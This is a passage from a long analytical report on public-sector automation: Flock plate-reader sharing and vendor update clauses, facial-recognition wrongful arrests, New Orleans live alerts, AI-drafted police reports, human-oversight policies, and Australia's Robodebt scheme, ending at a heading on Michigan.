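City officials and Flock disagree about who was responsible for the settings. The city's statement blames Flock for turning on National Lookup without permission. Police reported to the council that an administrator could switch either lookup on or off with a "single click", but that nobody from Flock had ever shown them the feature. Flock could not tell them how the settings came to be on because the software did not log such changes at the time. In its February email to California agencies, the company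 emphasized that customers control their data and can see their sharing settings at any time. A month later, it took "full accountability" for unintended out-of-state access in California in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), and admitted that limited logging made some causes impossible to determine. Its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said the company had relied on each agency and its lawyers to decide how to configure the tools.

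Without the logs, nobody can prove who changed the setting. Other cities had similar trouble, which makes an isolated local mistake less likely. In November 2025 the police chief of Santa Cruz told that city's council that someone had activated a national search tool in Flock's system, affecting agencies across California. *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed*, published by Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of the company, reproduces the statement. Still, if the settings were as visible as Flock says, Mountain View police could have found the problem by checking them at any point in those seventeen months.

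Three days after the *Voice* published its investigation, Canfield turned off all 30 cameras. In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (Canfield, 2026), he admitted giving residents assurances that did not match how the system worked. On February 24 the council voted unanimously to end the contract, for which the city had paid $154,650. Canfield had recommended this, though he still praised the cameras' help with burglaries and a reported kidnapping. The Mountain View Voice reported that one council member raised the possibility of letting police search Flock's database without contributing any cameras to it, but that colleagues objected.

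By then Flock had already disabled National Lookup for all California agencies in March 2025 and blocked new out-of-state sharing in June. But Mountain View's statewide lookup stayed on for another six months, because sharing within California is legal and only the city's own policy restricted it. A vendor that builds its safeguards around state law will not necessarily enforce a stricter local rule.

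### Upgrades that need no purchase

In its letter, the Berkeley board also pointed out that Section 2.4 of Flock's proposed agreement would have let the company upgrade the platform without the city's consent after the city had approved it. The same section appears in other customers' contracts, including one with Collin County, Texas (Flock Safety, 2025). Under it, Flock "may make any updates to system or platform that it deems necessary or useful" for purposes including quality, cost efficiency, legal compliance and the competitive strength of its products.

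The Texas version adds that updates will not reduce the quality of the service or materially change the terms of the agreement. This gives a city some protection, but its use policy is normally a separate document. An update could comply with the contract and still give officers a search tool that the policy's writers never considered.

The board called section 2.4 the mechanism that enabled the silent activation of the lookup settings in Mountain View. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Flock has no log of what happened and changing a customer's setting may not count as an update. The clause also has a legitimate use. A company that runs one platform for thousands of customers has to repair security flaws quickly, and some cities would remain exposed for longer if every city had to consent to every repair. Flock's blocks on out-of-state sharing were also changes to the platform.

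The board's proposed amendment mostly avoids this problem. Flock would need written consent only before it activated, modified or expanded features that affect data access, sharing or lookup. Ordinary security repairs could go ahead without consent. "Modified" would also cover changes that narrow access, so a city adopting this language might want to exempt those.

### From single devices to police platforms

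Updates matter more as vendors sell more of the equipment that a department uses. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the ACLU (Stanley and Yu, 2026), describes how Flock and Axon stopped cooperating in early 2025 as their products increasingly overlapped. Flock began with plate readers and Axon with stun guns, but both now sell plate readers, cameras, drones, emergency-call services and software for real-time crime centers. Both want to provide what they call the operating system of a police department. Flock was already offering a "public safety operating system" in a contract signed in 2023 (Flock Safety, 2023). Motorola Solutions offers a similar range of products without calling it an operating system.

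A computer's operating system is the software that every other program depends on. A police version would collect plate reads, video, emergency calls and case records in one place and let officers search them together. Stanley and Yu report that Flock also plans to connect its system to commercial data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information. A broker's "people lookup" service could let an officer who has located a car with a plate reader find its likely driver and that person's addresses and relatives, depending on what the broker sells. Vendors are also promoting AI that examines plate records for "suspicious" patterns of movement, which would flag drivers who aren't on any hot list.

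Much of this runs on the vendor's cloud servers, so the vendor keeps some control after the sale. It can disable a camera if a customer stops paying, and its employees may be able to see the data. In Dunwoody, Georgia, a resident obtained documents indicating that Flock employees had regularly watched live video, including from the gymnastics area of a Jewish community center. Stanley and Yu warn of worse risks, such as a vendor searching police files for information about its critics or altering evidence, but they do not document a police platform vendor doing either.

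Stanley and Yu also acknowledge that a large company can probably secure data better than most police departments could. Their preferred alternative is end-to-end encryption, in which the department scrambles its data before uploading it and keeps the only key. The vendor could then store the data but not read, search or analyze it, so departments would have to run the search and analysis software themselves. Stanley and Yu think local software is good enough for this. But this encryption would be hard to combine with the instant searches across many departments that make Flock's network attractive to detectives.

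### Berkeley's four systems and one missing assessment

In March 2026 Berkeley's council had to decide whether to build such a platform. It had already approved 16 fixed cameras in a separate 8–1 vote, when a police official said the cameras would not send alerts, according to CBS News' *Berkeley closer to installing Flock surveillance cameras throughout the city*. The city also had plate readers, and police now wanted drones and access to "community video streams", which are feeds volunteered by owners of private cameras. Flock would supply or connect all four systems. Through the city manager, the police department asked the council to accept an acquisition report and use policy for the drones, another report and policy for the video streams, and an updated policy for the fixed cameras (Buddenhagen, 2026, *Public Safety Technology*).

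The Police Accountability Board found that the four programs together could identify a car by its plate, bring up footage from nearby public and private cameras, and send a drone to follow it, "all automatically, on one screen". Each program had gone through its own assessment, but the board knew of none that covered the combined system. It asked the city to commission one before going further.

The number of unassessed combinations grows faster than the number of devices. Four devices get four individual assessments, but they can work together in eleven ways: six pairs, four groups of three, and all four at once. A fifth device would raise the number of combinations to 26. Most combinations may be harmless, and one assessment of the whole platform could cover those that matter, but a procedure that begins with a single device never requires one. Its answers can also be accurate but incomplete.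 For example, an assessment of fixed cameras could correctly state that they send no alerts, but omit that a plate reader's alert on the shared platform could lead an officer to their footage.

Police wanted to buy everything from Flock. They told the council that the company was the only vendor to meet all their criteria and that a unified system would be more secure than one assembled from parts. The board accepted that this would have practical benefits but warned that an outage or breach at Flock would affect every system at once, and that the city's bargaining power would shrink as officers came to depend on the platform. Board members had received the contract less than 27 hours before the meeting where they discussed it.

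The Criminal Law & Justice Center at UC Berkeley's law school made a related recommendation in its study of police drones, which appears in a meeting packet from the City of Berkeley (2026). The center argued that the city should exclude unwanted capabilities when it buys equipment, because police tend to use whatever is available even if a policy forbids it. Its examples include two California sheriffs who flew drones over largely peaceful protests in 2017. These are known cases of controversial use, so they can't show how often departments leave a forbidden feature alone. Still, buying drones without facial recognition software is easier to enforce than a rule against using it.

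On May 7, 2026, the council declined the roughly $2 million expansion and voted 5–4 to extend only the plate readers, for one year at $200,000, Piedmont Exedra reported. It sent the other technologies to competitive bidding "for each of the components and for their integration". Council member Igor Tregub said this would let the city assess the combined network and its cumulative effects. An earlier proposal to the council, published by the City of Berkeley (2026), had suggested considering a use policy for all the connected technologies, whichever company supplied them.

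The paperwork did not change as quickly. A June agenda packet from the City of Berkeley (2026) again listed community video streams and investigative software as separate submissions, each with its own acquisition report and use policy. The city could still add a combined assessment, but it was still reviewing technologies one at a time under its surveillance ordinance.

### Who makes the change, and who could catch it

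Berkeley police chose to expand the system, and the council was the right body to review that decision. It could do so because a local ordinance required police to ask. Where a contract lets a city official approve an expansion, as Mountain View's did for additional cameras, the council may learn of it only afterwards.

Police can also miss changes made by a vendor. A chief who doesn't know about a lookup tool cannot mention it to the council, and council members cannot ask about it. The people best placed to catch such changes are the lawyers who negotiate the contract and technical staff who compare the live settings with the use policy after each update. Many cities have nobody assigned to check the settings. Mountain View police concluded that they should have appointed a dedicated auditor or specialist before the system went live. In nearby Redwood City, incorrect settings allowed unauthorized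 agencies and Flock employees to search the city's data at least 99 times over two years, according to *Redwood City Police admit to improper street camera data sharing* (de Moraes, 2026).

Outside agencies are harder for a city to supervise, even when it has approved them, because their officers answer to other chiefs, who answer to other voters. Police in El Cajon, near San Diego, searched Mountain View's data about 7,000 times in thirteen months with the city's permission. During that period, California's attorney general sued El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. Mountain View withdrew its permission only after the *Voice* asked about the lawsuit. Lisa Femia, a lawyer at EFF, told the newspaper about another risk, "side door sharing", in which an approved agency runs a search for someone else and passes on the result. A local auditor would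 see an ordinary search by a trusted partner.

Supervising these agencies takes a body with authority over more than one city, such as a court, an attorney general or a state legislature. An Illinois state audit, for instance, found that federal border agents had gained access to the state's plate data through National Lookup. Even a legal settlement may not end the sharing permanently. Civil-liberties groups sued Marin County, California, in 2021 for sharing plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies, and settled the following year. In October 2026 they said the sheriff's office had reportedly given such agencies direct access again as recently as 2024, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Marin County Sheriff's Office Shared Automated License Plate Reader Information*.

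In 2026, California legislators considered a bill that would have limited how long police statewide could keep license plate data, how they could access it and with whom they could share it, according to CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026). The bill failed, as had several earlier attempts since 2022, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

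## How the machine's part in a decision grows and the human check weakens

A machine also gains authority when people check its output less carefully. Rules for police AI usually require a human in the loop, a person who must review the machine's output before the agency acts on it. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Nobody votes on this kind of change, and it leaves few records, so the public mostly learns of it from lawsuits and journalists.

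### From a possible match to an arrest

When detectives have only a picture of a suspect, they can compare it with a database of booking photographs, as San Diego's officers did with their tablet photographs. The culprit may not be in the database, and a large database contains many lookalikes. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of 250,000 photographs would then produce two or three false matches on average, even if none of the photographs showed the culprit.

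Police rules usually allow for this by treating a match as a lead that officers must confirm with other evidence. St. Louis's policy calls the results "nonscientific" and warns officers not to base a decision on them alone. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case there in which two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform. Detectives uploaded a blurry still of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene.

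Officers then showed photographs of six men to Feldman, who had a brain injury from the attack and remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure. After a detective encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, he picked Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed the complaint, which said only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024 after a judge excluded the identification.

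The software suggested Gatlin only as one of several candidates. That suggestion gained authority when the detectives stopped looking for evidence that might have cleared him. The photo lineup depended on the software's match, although it looked like an independent check. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that a witness will naturally choose that person. Yu and Wessler, who compiled a list of known wrongful arrests for the ACLU in 2026, attribute at least seven of them to lineups tainted in this way.

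Many other departments did the same. The Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. These departments aren't a random sample, and the count includes any department that did this at least once, so it doesn't measure how often it happened.

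Officials who receive a facial recognition match secondhand may also not learn that it came from software. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation, so a single unverified search looked like agreement between investigations. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

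In most known cases, police could have cleared the person with a routine check. The examples below come from Yu and Wessler and from the Post.

| Person | Arrest | What police could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene, which pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Oliver's full tattoo sleeves, a visible difference from the suspect |
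| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, 2021 | Social media posts placing Williams in Oklahoma |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Woodruff was eight months pregnant |
| Jason Vernau | Miami, 2024 | The time and amount of Vernau's own, legitimate bank transaction |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | A difference of eight inches in height and seventy pounds in weight |

Yu and Wessler count 14 people. Their list omits Vernau; Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024; and a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville, Florida, whose case Payne (2026) describes in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Adding these three brings the total to at least 17. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that a North Carolina man spent more than 50 days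 in jail over a Jacksonville crime he did not commit. The true number is unknown, because only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure when the Post investigated, and few departments keep records of their searches.

Seventeen arrests over about seven years is a small number for a tool that one vendor, Clearview AI, says it has supplied to 3,100 departments. Police also credit facial recognition with solving difficult cases. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators followed the rule that a match is only a lead, and used facial recognition alongside phone-location data and social media posts. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

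### Better software and stricter rules

Facial recognition performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but nobody has independently tested it as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. The best algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. More accurate software should mean fewer false leads, but it would not have helped Vernau, because the bank had sent police a video of the wrong customer and the software correctly identified Vernau in it.

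In November 2026 Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know they were supposed to treat facial recognition results as intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Officers had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Training could correct both mistakes. It might have done less in St. Louis, where the lead detective said in court that he did not consider his methods a reliable way to identify a suspect.

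Detroit adopted a firmer rule in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested. Officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. A reviewer can check whether the request contains other evidence, which is easier than judging whether a detective treated a match with enough caution. Searches have fallen 91 per cent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests in Detroit, all before the settlement, but three cases are too few to prove that the rule prevented more. Indiana has put a similar rule into state law.

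Courts may push other departments the same way. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the Florence detective who had sought the arrest. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing. The Post had earlier found four uncorroborated arrests by Florence police, one of which ended in a guilty plea. The local prosecutor had defended letting officers use "common sense". The ruling makes that approach riskier, but only when the person arrested finds out about the search and can afford to sue.

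### Live alerts in New Orleans

In the cases so far, detectives started with a crime and looked for the person who committed it, whereas live facial recognition searches the street for people on a list. In 2022 the New Orleans city council replaced a ban on facial recognition with an ordinance that allowed police to search for a specific suspect in a violent crime, but not to use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". For every search, police must send a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, which returns a match only if at least two trained examiners agree on it. Police must also report the searches to the council.

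From early 2023, officers used a much faster system. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has a network of private cameras outside homes and businesses, and about 200 of them can recognize faces. When one matched a passer-by with someone on the nonprofit's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Officers quickly researched the person, went to the location and tried to make an arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

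Project NOLA claims that its facial recognition cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests. The number comes from its Facebook posts, and nobody can verify it. The official procedure had helped in one arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that it was slow and often returned nothing. Officers have a reason to avoid a check this cumbersome, and here they could do so without asking the council. The police department's mandatory reports to the council included none of the Project NOLA cases, and most of the detailed arrest reports that the Post examined did not mention facial recognition.

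Under the ordinance, two specialist examiners had to agree on a match before an officer received it. The alerts removed that step, so an officer received a name first and had to check it in the street, perhaps while the person was walking away. The council also lost control over whom police looked for. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that the watch list had about 250 people on it. Government agencies wanted some of them, while Lagarde was tracking others on his own initiative because he believed they were involved in serious crime.

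Officers did sometimes make further checks. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief asked Lagarde for help and received a possible name. The detective compared the man's tattoos with pictures on social media and obtained an arrest warrant before Lagarde added the man to the watch list. An alert led police to him a few days later, and he pleaded guilty to theft. A police sergeant told the Post that the detective had asked only for video and that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role.

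New Orleans's chief prosecutor, Jason Williams, compared a tip from Lagarde to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window. The comparison is reasonable for unsolicited tips, but in many cases officers had approached Lagarde. As The Marshall Project (2025) points out, the 2022 rules were written for searches by police. A private organization could therefore give officers the results of searches that the ordinance would not have let them run themselves.

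The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the alerts to officers' phones in April 2025 and ordered a review. The alerts still went to Project NOLA's staff, who passed the locations of wanted people to the police by phone, text and email. The staff may catch some of the software's errors, but they work for the organization whose product needs checking. Biometric Update reported in December that the network had reopened to police with the live alerts still suspended.

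Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails, obtained by a privacy researcher through records requests, that show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 to locate suspects. When the researcher filed a complaint, the department replied that these requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. The council had considered an ordinance to authorize and regulate the arrangement but postponed the vote. Officers continued to get help from the network, although the council kept its power to decide and the 2022 rules remained in force.

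### Sending a drone

Police can also respond to an alert by sending a drone. In March 2026, New Orleans police announced plans to use drones as first responders that would observe a scene before officers arrived, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. In August, the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on drone operations (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026).

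When a dispatcher reads an emergency call and launches a drone, a person decides to send it. But if software launches the drone automatically in response to a plate reader's alert, a person sees the result only once the drone is overhead. The council's quarterly reports would show a switch from dispatcher to automatic launches only if they recorded what prompted each launch and whether a person approved it.

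### Police reports drafted by software

Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses generative AI to turn the transcript into a narrative report. The officer must then review and finalize the draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 524* (2025). Officers used to recall an event and decide what to write, but now the software first selects what to include and the officer decides whether to change it.

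Prosecutors and judges rely on police reports, often long after the officer's memory has faded. Software that drafts a report from audio has no reliable way to include something the officer saw but nobody mentioned, so the officer has to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. Some errors are obvious, as when report-writing software in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, an episode Techdirt recalled in July 2026. An officer reading quickly would be more likely to miss a plausible error, such as a threat attributed to the wrong person.

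An outsider can judge the officer's review only by comparing the draft with the final report. *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025), an EFF investigation republished by Techdirt, argues that Draft One seems deliberately designed to avoid such audits. EFF adds that Draft One hides which passages the software wrote, so an officer challenged in court could blame the software for a false statement and nobody could easily check. EFF campaigns against these products and is inferring Axon's intentions, but the officer's review is just as hard to check whatever Axon intended.

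Draft One's main selling point is that it saves time. Axon has said that it halves the time officers spend writing reports, and the company's chief executive has suggested that it could free up a quarter of an officer's working time. The police department in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months, found that it did not save time and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Results may differ in other departments because their reports and routines are different.

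Careful checking also uses up the time that automated drafting saves. Suppose a report on a 30-minute incident normally takes an officer 40 minutes to write, and the software cuts this to 20. Replaying the whole recording would take longer than the 20 minutes saved. A department that counts on the full saving therefore relies on officers to check from memory, or to check only the passages that look doubtful.

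California's SB 524 makes this review easier to examine. An official report written with AI must name the program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must also keep the first draft, which California Penal Code section 13663 defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An AI draft does not count as the officer's own statement. LCW, a law firm that advises public agencies, says that departments must keep drafts as long as they keep the final report, and that the software must log who used it, who made changes and which video it drew on.

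The saved draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see what the officer changed, which is why EFF considers this part of the law significant. But if officers sign most drafts unchanged, that may be because the software is accurate or because they aren't reading closely. An auditor would have to compare a sample of reports with the recordings to find out which.

### Why a required human check often fails

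Governments rely on the same safeguard far beyond policing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine. The best known is Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are significant. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal system has a high impact. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", as a Washington State law does for government decisions that use facial recognition.

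Rules against solely automated decisions don't cover most of the cases that concern the public, because a person makes the final decision in those cases. Police officers arrested Gatlin and a judge could have released him, so the decision was never solely automated. An agency can also satisfy such a rule by adding an official who approves everything. Requiring human discretion goes further, since the official can reject the machine's output, but Green finds that people are bad at knowing when to do so. None of the seven policies that require meaningful human involvement defines it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the machine, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

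Automation bias can lead an official to fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. One study that Green cites found that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. If one match in five had been right, for instance, they would have accepted three in five. London authorities told the Post that the program had never led to a false arrest, which is possible even with many wrong matches if officers check people's identities after stopping them.

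Experience does not remove the problem. The Post describes a 2012 study by a University College London neuroscientist in which fingerprint examiners were given computer-ranked lists of possible matches. They were more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list, which suggests that the ranking influenced comparisons they were supposed to make themselves.

Other evidence suggests that people don't simply obey the machine. American judges often detain defendants whom software recommends releasing before trial, and studies find that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff who used a risk score to decide which families to investigate overrode many of its errors. They may have had an advantage over an officer comparing two photographs, because they could weigh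 the score against other information about a family. These studies suggest that some staff can correct a machine's mistakes under the right conditions, but an agency can't assume that its staff will.

Green's second objection is that a human check makes a poor system easier to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors to junior staff. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how responsibility can become unclear when there are two checks, since each may seem less important because of the other. A trained state examiner picked his photograph from hundreds that the software returned, and police relied partly on that choice. After the error came to light, a state police spokeswoman said the state relies on investigators to corroborate its leads.

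Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before using it for important decisions. In the first stage, the agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human check works. If the algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person in charge. In the second stage, the agency would publish its explanation and wait for public review and approval.

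For facial recognition, this would mean testing detectives with realistic, poor-quality images, including searches where the culprit is not in the database, and measuring how often they reject every candidate. Few police departments could run such a test alone, but several could run one together. The test should also compare the results with ordinary police work, in which people make mistakes too. The National Registry of Exonerations has recorded 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of its total.

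The proposal is weaker against slow change. Officers who check carefully during a test may stop after two years of mostly correct results, so the evidence would need renewing. The proposal also depends on an agency adopting a system. New Orleans police had no contract with Project NOLA and said they did not own or manage its system, so there was no adoption to review. And the approval stage would rely on elected bodies, which may approve systems with little scrutiny. An Oakland committee accepted money for a surveillance hub in under two minutes.

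### AI agents in police work

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over several steps, choosing each step itself. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, warns of "agentic policing" in Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Police would put camera footage, case files and other records into one system and ask it for the most likely suspect. Police and prosecutors would then have to check whether the answer was right, and Ferguson says "we've never started with an answer and made people work backwards."

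In St. Louis, detectives started with a name from facial recognition software and then found a witness to support it. An AI agent could make this problem worse by supplying supporting evidence along with the name. An officer can compare two faces, even if not reliably, but checking a conclusion drawn from thousands of records might take as long as the original investigation. If police asked it to, an agent could also search for evidence that clears a suspect, such as the social media posts that placed Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma.

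Ferguson describes a system that police could soon have, but the products Stateline covers are more limited. Mark43, a software company that serves more than 300 public safety agencies, sells one tool that drafts reports and another that summarizes cases for investigators. Dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating these tools. Arkansas is building a platform to connect police data across the state and support more advanced AI analysis.

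Mark43 responds to such concerns by saying that agencies choose which AI features to turn on and who can use them, and that the system logs AI-assisted activity. Other vendors and some police agencies add that officers remain responsible for checking the output. These controls are useful, and Mountain View would have benefited from a log of who changed its plate-reader settings. But the police department, not the council, usually decides which optional features to turn on.

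The Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank, recommends independent testing before agencies use such systems and continued monitoring afterwards. A log made for these purposes would need to include the other suspects an agent considered and the evidence it set aside, as well as the name it returned. Defendants would also need to know that the log exists. Gatlin's lawyer first read about the facial recognition search in the police report, but most of the New Orleans officers had left their use of facial recognition out of their reports.

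## When benefits agencies removed human checks

Unlike the police, benefits agencies automate to pay people correctly and recover overpayments. Three agencies removed or weakened a human check, and official inquiries later documented the results in detail. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both used averaged wages as proof of wrongdoing. The Dutch tax administration reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit over small faults in parents' paperwork. Simple rules caused much of the harm, and the software in Australia and Michigan made its decisions without machine learning.

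### How Robodebt turned a discrepancy into a debt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients declared with the figures their employers gave the tax office. A mismatch only prompted further checks. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if questions remained, required the employer to supply exact payment details. This account comes from the overview of the 2023 Royal Commission report, as reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

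Under Robodebt, the department still compared income records but no longer investigated mismatches. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year. It then charged the recipient for every fortnight in which that average was too high for the benefit paid. Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters.

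The department removed the human check in stages. In 2015 it ran a pilot and a manual version, in which staff still handled cases but treated the tax data as sufficient if the recipient didn't reply. The department had therefore dropped the most important safeguard, confirming earnings with the employer, before it automated the reviews. A limited online release followed in July 2016. From September the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year. The government also extended the scheme twice to cover more tax years. The program operated under four names before late 2019, according to Services Australia, the department's successor.

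Nobody properly evaluated the pilot, although it had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, which meant that most people could expect an averaged debt. By late January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through it.

### One false debt, worked through

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. The Australian tax year begins in July, so the employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 over each of the 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

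| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged wages | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit claimed and paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual wages | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | A$50 | A$50 |

The person truthfully reported no income from January to June and received the right amount. Averaging makes it appear that the department overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. Robodebt could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435. The person actually owes nothing, because Australian law bases the benefit on actual earnings in each fortnight.

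If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, averaging would have given A$2,000 for the first 13 fortnights and nothing afterwards, with no resulting debt. But employers only had to name the tax year. The error was most likely for people with irregular work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

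People needed old payslips to disprove such a debt. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years.

### Why the warnings in Australia failed

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Yet the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal.

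By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, had a chance to stop the scheme. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that accepted averaging "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the process had since changed to address it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

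The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report against critics, so the failed outside review made the program easier to defend.

Staff also raised concerns. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a February 2017 email in which an official told the head of Human Services of "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and calculated debts. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the averaging was not permissible. The department that had commissioned the advice never had it finalized, and nobody acted on it.

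Recipients who appealed often won. *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister's statement published by the Australian Department of Social Services, cites at least 424 cases in which a tribunal ruled against averaging. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports another 114 rulings that accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. Human Services recalculated the debt of each person who won but kept using averaging. It did not appeal, which might have led to a ruling from the tribunal's higher tier. The lower tier's decisions were not public, so other recipients did not learn from them that averaging had been rejected.

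Two Federal Court cases in 2019 ended the practice. The department reduced the first claimant's debt to zero in the hope of avoiding a judgment, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt, and in November the government announced that it would stop relying on such data alone. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts.

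Nobody knows what share of those people owed money, because the department never obtained the fortnightly earnings needed to work it out. The total cost to the government, including later class actions, has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these failures. The Commission recommended that officials attach to the budget proposal any legal advice about the need for legislation, and that the tribunal's successor publish lower-tier rulings that matter for policy. It also wanted agencies to release the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

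### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

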